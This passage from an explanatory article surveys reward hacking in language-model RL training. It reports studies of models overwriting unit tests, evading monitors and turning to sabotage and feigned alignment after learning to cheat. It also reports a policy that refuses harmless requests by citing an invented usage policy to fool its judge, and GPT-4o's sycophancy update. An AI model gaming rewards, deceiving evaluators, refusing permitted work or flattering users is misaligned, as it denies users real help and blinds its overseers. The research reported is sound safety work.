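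To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list that refers to train 0 fails. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed the first check and failed the second, including 184 on the 250 hardest. GPT-5 gave four. The models that the researchers believed had no RLVR training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gave none.

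This comparison alone doesn't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the open OLMo-3 models took no shortcuts despite their RLVR training. OLMo-3.1, which had longer RL training, took 13. GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts with more reasoning, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The longer runs may have found the shortcut more often, but a model that puts more effort into a difficult puzzle may also just be less likely to leave it unanswered.

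A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check and the other with the check that renames objects, and changed nothing else. They scored both copies on both checks. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its ordinary score kept rising while its score with renamed objects stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with renamed objects, the difference stayed near zero. The experiment covered only one model and one type of puzzle, but it shows that a naturally occurring gap in a verifier can be enough to produce reward hacking, and that closing the gap can prevent it.

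### Tampering with tests, and its wider effects

In coding tasks, the policy can sometimes change the verifier itself. Models have overwritten unit tests, deleted the checks inside them, replaced the scoring function, or ended a program before the tests could fail. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) saw a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learn to replace its tests, though no prompt or example encouraged it. Penalizing attempts that a monitor flagged often taught the model to evade the monitor. Including easier problems reduced the hacking.

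Easier problems probably help because they let the model earn reward without tampering. If seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes by tampering, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a genuine solution. On an easier problem, several honest attempts would also pass, so the advantage for tampering would be smaller. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that policies able to change their verifier learn to do so most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

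SFT can also teach a model reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned six models on data where only 1.2% of the examples contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of RL, and their true performance collapsed. Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. Keeping only examples that really solved the task removed the hacking learned from SFT, but filtering the data with the same faulty verifier would keep the hacks.

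Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through prompts or additional training documents, then trained it with RL in some of Anthropic's own coding environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, although the training had rewarded none of these behaviors. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the bad behavior persisted in agent tasks.

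Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the behavior no longer spread. This suggests that the harm came partly from the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden. Because the researchers had first taught the model how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often the behavior would spread without that help.

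## Learned judges as the reward

Developers can often close a loophole in a verifier by reading and fixing its rule, but many tasks have no such rule. No program can check whether a condolence letter is kind or an explanation is clear, so the reward has to come from an opinion, usually the score of a reward model or another judge.

Such a score is a *proxy reward*, because training maximizes the score while the developer wants quality. A judge's errors tend to depend on an answer's form, such as its length, tone or layout, which the policy controls. The judge has also learned only from answers that existed before RL began, so its scores may become inaccurate as the policy changes and writes answers unlike those. Researchers measure the damage with a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator that is used as a stand-in for true quality and never to reward the policy.

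### Close scores and score variance

Suppose a judge scores eight answers to the same prompt, giving seven 7.0 and the last 7.1. The mean is 7.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of 0.0875 / 0.033 = +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The advantages would be the same if a verifier marked one answer correct and the other seven wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so a slight preference has the same effect as the difference between right and wrong.

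A small difference in a judge's confidence can produce a gap of 0.1. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges that choose a whole number from 0 to 9. To break ties, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that puts all its probability on 7 then gives 7.0, and one that puts 90% on 7 and 10% on 8 gives 7.1. If such differences are random, they cancel out over many groups and only make training noisier. But if answers that end with a compliment consistently get the extra 0.1, GRPO reinforces compliments in otherwise tied groups as strongly as it would reinforce correct arithmetic. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight it would give the answer with the extra 0.1 an advantage of only 0.0875, a tenth of what a lone correct attempt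 gets from a verifier.

Without the division, however, close scores slow learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little across the starting policy's answers, the objective is nearly flat, so policy-gradient training raises both the proxy reward and the true reward slowly. This can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

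For example, suppose a policy gives a good, a middling and a bad answer with equal probability. Judge A scores them 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00, which is the right order. Judge B scores them 8, 2 and 3, which puts the bad answer above the middling one. The gradient on the good answer's logit is that answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This is about 0.003 with judge A and 1.2 with judge B, so the policy initially learns to prefer the good answer several hundred times faster with judge B, even though judge B is less accurate.

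Which judge works best also depends on the policy being trained. If a judge separates wrong answers from right ones but gives every right answer a 9, its scores will vary for a weak policy's answers and be almost identical for a strong policy's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore criticizes benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy alone or without regard to the model they will train. GRPO's normalization removes most of the difference between judges A and B. In a group containing one of each answer, the good answer's advantage would be +1.2 with one judge and +1.4 with the other. But normalization magnifies any noise in judge A's scores by the same factor as the real differences.

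### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains on a proxy for too long. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy using either PPO or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

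As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain fades, and each method has its own values. Under the RL formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back where it started at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, chosen for illustration, it gains 1.8 by $d = 4.5$ and has lost all of that by $d = 12.2$. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite. The best-of-n formula passed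 a stricter test, because the researchers chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, and more preference data also improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

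The decline requires errors in the proxy that grow as the policy moves away from the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expected errors of this kind to cause most of the decline. Random noise can't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and quality has three times the variance of the noise. Then three quarters of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

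Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods and found that the RL curve also described how their win rates changed with distance from the starting model. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Stopping early, penalizing distance and refreshing the judge

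The simplest remedy is to stop training when quality peaks. The proxy score doesn't show when that happens, so the developer needs an independent measure of quality. If that measure is accurate and inexpensive, it might have been a better reward than the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found that, in their runs, a KL penalty was no better than stopping early. Among policies that had moved equally far from the starting policy, those trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

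Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the judge has learned from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the gain in quality is at most

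$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. Once $K$ reaches this term, moving farther cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Extra data raises it slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds only about 11%.

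To test the predicted scaling, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the starting policy's answers, rather than RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL moves the policy much farther from its starting point for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n sampling may be much too strict for RL.

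Refreshing the judge addresses the cause more directly. The developer collects new preferences on the current policy's answers, retrains the judge and continues training the policy. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit assuming that every new judge has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and that the distances add up. Splitting a distance $d$ among $k$ judges then adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. In the illustration above, using four judges instead of one would raise the gain at $d = 4.5$ from 1.8 to 4.3. But they did not test this, and the formula must fail when the intervals become very short, since it predicts unlimited gains as $k$ grows. Refreshing also does nothing about ordinary noise in the labels.

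Each refresh of the judge requires new labels and another training run. DeepSeek cited reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining as reasons for dropping learned process reward models from R1. Both reasons apply equally to a judge that scores whole answers.

### A small judge in place of the rule check

A judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In some runs, the reward came from a rule that checks the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, then scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5.

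| Test accuracy after training | 0.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With the judge as the reward and no regularization, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The policy added excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score.

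The KL penalty helped the larger policy far more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Part of the difference may be due to when the researchers measured accuracy. The table gives results after training, and without regularization, accuracy with the judge had peaked early in the run. Stopping at that peak might have prevented much of the accuracy loss that the penalty prevented. But the penalty can reduce accuracy when the reward is reliable. With the rule check, it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight points.

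*Gradient regularization* subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. This favors policies for which small changes in the weights barely change the reward. The rationale is that similar answers should have similar true quality. If adding a bracket raises the judge's score from 1 to 5, at least one of those scores is probably wrong. Avoiding sharp peaks in the judge's score should therefore keep the policy where the judge is accurate.

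Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't cover text, so their experiments are more relevant. With the judge as the reward, gradient regularization gave the best accuracy for both policies. In the unregularized run, the gradient's length rose as reward hacking began. The method requires a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted weights, but it can reuse the same attempts. In one set of runs, it increased the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the attempts took 7.4 seconds.

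They also tried periodically replacing the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the penalty while keeping the reference fixed did not work as well, which fits their explanation that the resets lead training to flatter regions. But for one of the four models tested, the resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

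Gradient regularization is weak against a judge that is wrong over a wide region. If a judge prefers longer answers at every length, its reward has no sharp peak to avoid, so the method would probably do little to stop answers from growing. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could even steer training toward such errors, although they did not see this happen in their experiments, which used policies with at most 3 billion parameters.

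### Judges that reason before they score

A judge may improve if it reasons before giving a score. Liu and colleagues compared judges that do this with judges that score directly. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores.

The direct judges learned only the gold judge's scores, through SFT. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO then rewarded them more the closer their scores came to the gold judge's. This stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

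The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with each judge as the reward. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy. The gold judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

With direct judges, the results resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies eventually scored close to a perfect 9 with the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but the decline happened with every size of judge. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

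With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This would count as a success by the usual standard, since the gold judge had no part in scoring the policy during training.

But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it claimed that a usage policy prohibited the task. It then added text suggesting that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a usage policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge treated the made-up policy as real and scored the refusal highly. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's instructions already told it to give very low scores to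 answers written to manipulate it, and rewriting those instructions to target this strategy did not help.

The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6% of its comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), although it is a small model and had learned mainly to avoid the task. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

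A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers at a time, did well on both parts, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It expanded the user's request with requirements that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, which put the other answer at a disadvantage. Training with this judge took about six times as long because the judge had to compare the attempts in each group with one another. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama one, so how well such deception works depends on the model.

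Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop applying once a policy could actively manipulate its judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. The Llama policy is far less capable than the judges it fooled, but GRPO reinforces any text that happens to earn a high score, so the policy didn't need a plan to deceive them.

### Why agreement on a test set did not predict this

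Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 existing answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct, 14B, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
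| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deception |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained by RL alone | 85.1 | Stayed low despite high rewards |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained by RL alone | 86.0 | Stayed low despite high rewards |

The direct 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only training with the smaller judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally but had opposite effects on the policies trained with them.

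The 738 answers came from ordinary models that were not trying to exploit any judge. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that always earns a 9. There is a 93% chance that none of the 738 answers contains it, in which case the trick would not affect the judge's agreement score. In RL, the policy samples about a thousand answers per step, so the trick is likely to appear within the first few dozen steps. Each time it appears, GRPO makes it more common. A low average error on a fixed test set therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to use in RL, which trains the policy toward the answers the judge scores highest.

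The reason gold scores kept rising with some reasoning judges is less certain. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential, since reasoning judges trained by RL alone did not produce this rise. Judges that imitated about 980 tokens of reasoning also led to higher gold scores than those that imitated about 200 or 40. A likely explanation is that a judge trained to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning also reproduces its mistakes, so a policy that learns to fool the trained judge fools the gold judge too. But with a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell, though less than with a direct judge of the same size.

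If that explanation is right, refreshing the judge with new labels from gpt-oss-120b would not help, because gpt-oss-120b would again give the deceptive refusals high scores. The new labels would have to come from people or from a model without the same weakness. Early stopping based on the gold score would also fail, since that score never fell.

An *ensemble*, which scores each answer with several judges and uses the average or the lowest score, helps when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges approves 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.1%, but if they share the same weakness, all three approve 10%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimization. Liu and colleagues also suggest ensembles but did not test them. Their results suggest that related judges may share weaknesses. The three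 judges that the policy fooled were hardly independent, since OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They studied judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference answer. As earlier work had found, some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a single "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct.

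GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates to get the trick's *exposure*, the expected number of times it earns a reward in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{share of attempts using the trick} \times \text{judge's false-positive rate}$$

where 256 is the number of attempts per step. Suppose the policy answers "{" in 2% of attempts and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, for an exposure of 3.5. If the policy writes only "Thought process:" in 0.5% of attempts and the judge accepts that 86% of the time, the exposure is 1.1. The policy should exploit "{" first, although the judge is more likely to accept the other trick.

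The untrained policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, used any of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. The researchers therefore added the tricks in varying amounts to a short SFT stage, then ran GRPO for 300 steps with one of seven judges. The policy began exploiting a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the highest starting frequency in two.

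The tricks made up about a quarter of the SFT examples in those runs, far more than a real data set would contain. In six further runs, the researchers added only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were correct, including the range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was fine-tuned from, but it accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

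Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which fits the earlier finding that policies tamper with tests more when honest reward is scarce. In these runs, an accepted trick's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the gap.

A developer could use this audit to decide which flaws to fix first, but fixing one may only delay exploitation briefly. When the researchers blocked the trick that had been exploited first, the policy found another only 10 to 20 steps later than it had found the first in the original run. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first trick takes over. In several runs, the policy later switched to a trick that the judge accepted more often.

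Choosing a different judge worked better. No policy exploited xVerify, a judge with half a billion parameters that accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems. A newer Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters accepted "{" on about 85% of problems. An ensemble that includes xVerify and takes the lowest score from its judges would have rejected almost all of these tricks. But the audit covers only known tricks, and would not have included the invented usage policies that Liu and colleagues found by reading answers after training.

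### User approval and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later.

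One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

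A small change in weights can be enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point lower than a frank one, while the user-feedback reward scores it two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery costs the policy 0.4 points overall, so training discourages it. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery gains 0.2 points and training encourages it. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

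The evidence that user feedback caused the problem is limited. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It has not published results from training with and without the feedback reward.

The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if training had taught it to please them. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

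Most of the remedies above would not have addressed this problem, because they try to keep a policy where the judge accurately predicts what people prefer, and here the preferences themselves were part of the problem. A larger reward model trained on the same clicks would predict approval more accurately and might reward flattery more consistently. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that their experiments left out this mismatch between what labelers choose and what people want. A KL penalty or a shorter run could have limited how sycophantic the model became, but it would also have limited whatever useful things the model learned from the feedback.

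OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good.

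## Rubrics that split a judgement into separate criteria

A judge that gives one overall score has to decide what matters in an answer and how much each thing counts. A rubric settles both in advance. A person or, more often, another language model writes a list of yes-or-no items for each prompt and gives each one a weight. The judge then decides only whether the answer meets each item, and a formula turns those decisions into a reward.

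*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. The table lists five of the rubric's seven items, slightly shortened, with the verdicts on two invented attempts. Attempt 1 calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it, while attempt 2 recommends 150 mEq without showing a calculation.

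| Item | Weight | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fails to mention the risks of correcting too quickly | −1 | Yes | No |

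Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows, where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 otherwise:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The weights add up to 17, ignoring signs. Attempt 1 gets (5 + 2) / 17 = 0.41, and attempt 2 gets (5 + 4 + 1) / 17 = 0.59. The ranking is sensible here, but a weighted sum lets minor items make up for a crucial one. The question was about the dose, yet an attempt that met every requirement except the dose would get 0.71, more than attempt 2.

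If the rubric has a single item and a fixed rule replaces the judge, the formula gives 1 or 0, as a verifier does. With several items, attempts that would all fail a pass-or-fail check can still get different scores, so there are fewer groups with identical scores, which give GRPO no training signal.

### Gains over a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% better on GPQA Diamond. These gains are relative. For example, the 28% gain that Scale AI reported on its *rubrics as rewards*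 page, for an earlier version of the result, was a rise from 24.9% to 31.9%.

The best method had the judge read the rubric and then give one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. The result is therefore stronger evidence for giving the judge a rubric than for grading each item separately. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from answers that it overrates. The gain was smaller on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice and much less open to this problem.

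A smaller experiment separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
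| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added about 8 points to the plain overall score. A rubric written without a reference answer added about as much, and a rubric written from one added 12. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric significantly better than the overall score with a reference answer, but the two differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

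Changing the details of the rubric had little effect. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the labels that marked each item's importance raised it to 38.8%. Removing the items about mistakes to avoid made no difference. The researchers suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

Rubrics also helped judges of every size tested to pick an answer approved by practitioners over a deliberately damaged version more often, and the smallest judges improved the most.

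### Credit for items the answer does not meet

A rubric reward can rise more than quality does, either because the judge credits items that the answer doesn't meet or because the answer meets the items and is still poor. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

To find judge errors, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items before training, or gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92%.

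Their *exploitation rate* concerns only what the policy has recently learned. Every 25 steps, they listed the items that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits the 150 mEq dose (weight 5) and the explanation of partial correction (weight 4), and all three panel models reject the explanation. The rate is then 4/9, or 44%.

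| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points when trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini.

The rate could rise somewhat even if the policy never exploited the judge's errors. Once the policy stops improving, few new credits are deserved, so ordinary grading mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. The scores are more direct evidence of harm. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 even though the training reward kept rising. The HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 graded with the physicians' rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell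 to 0.277. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316.

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which language models sorted into three types of error:

- **Partly met items (36%).** The item had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. In the bicarbonate example, this would be an answer that states the formula without applying it.
- **Implied content (35%).** The judge credited something the answer never stated. An answer that recommends 150 mEq might get credit for explaining why the correction should be partial, although it gives no reason.
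- **Loose matches (29%).** The judge accepted a related or vaguer claim, such as "the patient has an acid-base problem" in place of "severe acidosis".

The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many false credits as the weaker one, but the three types of error made up nearly the same shares for both. The grading instructions already required an answer to meet every part of an item to get credit for it, so stricter wording may not help much. Splitting items with several parts into separate items should remove many errors of the most common type.

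The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives met and unmet items equal importance. The panel models scored 79 to 81 out of 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80. So when gpt-oss-120b and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right, and part of the 15% to 21% may reflect stricter grading. The answers the experts labelled also came from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against any of these judges.

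### Answers that meet the items and get worse

To find out what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

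| Rating without the rubric | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

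The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more, but they also contained more false claims and more padding.

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward adding things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was on items that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% was on items that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. Training raised the share of inclusion items that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers became particularly common, and answers met 60.4% of the items that asked for them, up from 25.6%.

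The bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance. Even its negative item penalizes an omission. An answer could earn full marks on all five items and then add several paragraphs of false claims about other drugs without losing any points.

This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a policy on better-balanced rubrics. Their instructions for judging without a rubric may also have inflated the preference for the base model, because judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

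The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without a rubric preferred the base model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. A likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew to only 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times for the other prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, but that cannot explain these ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them.

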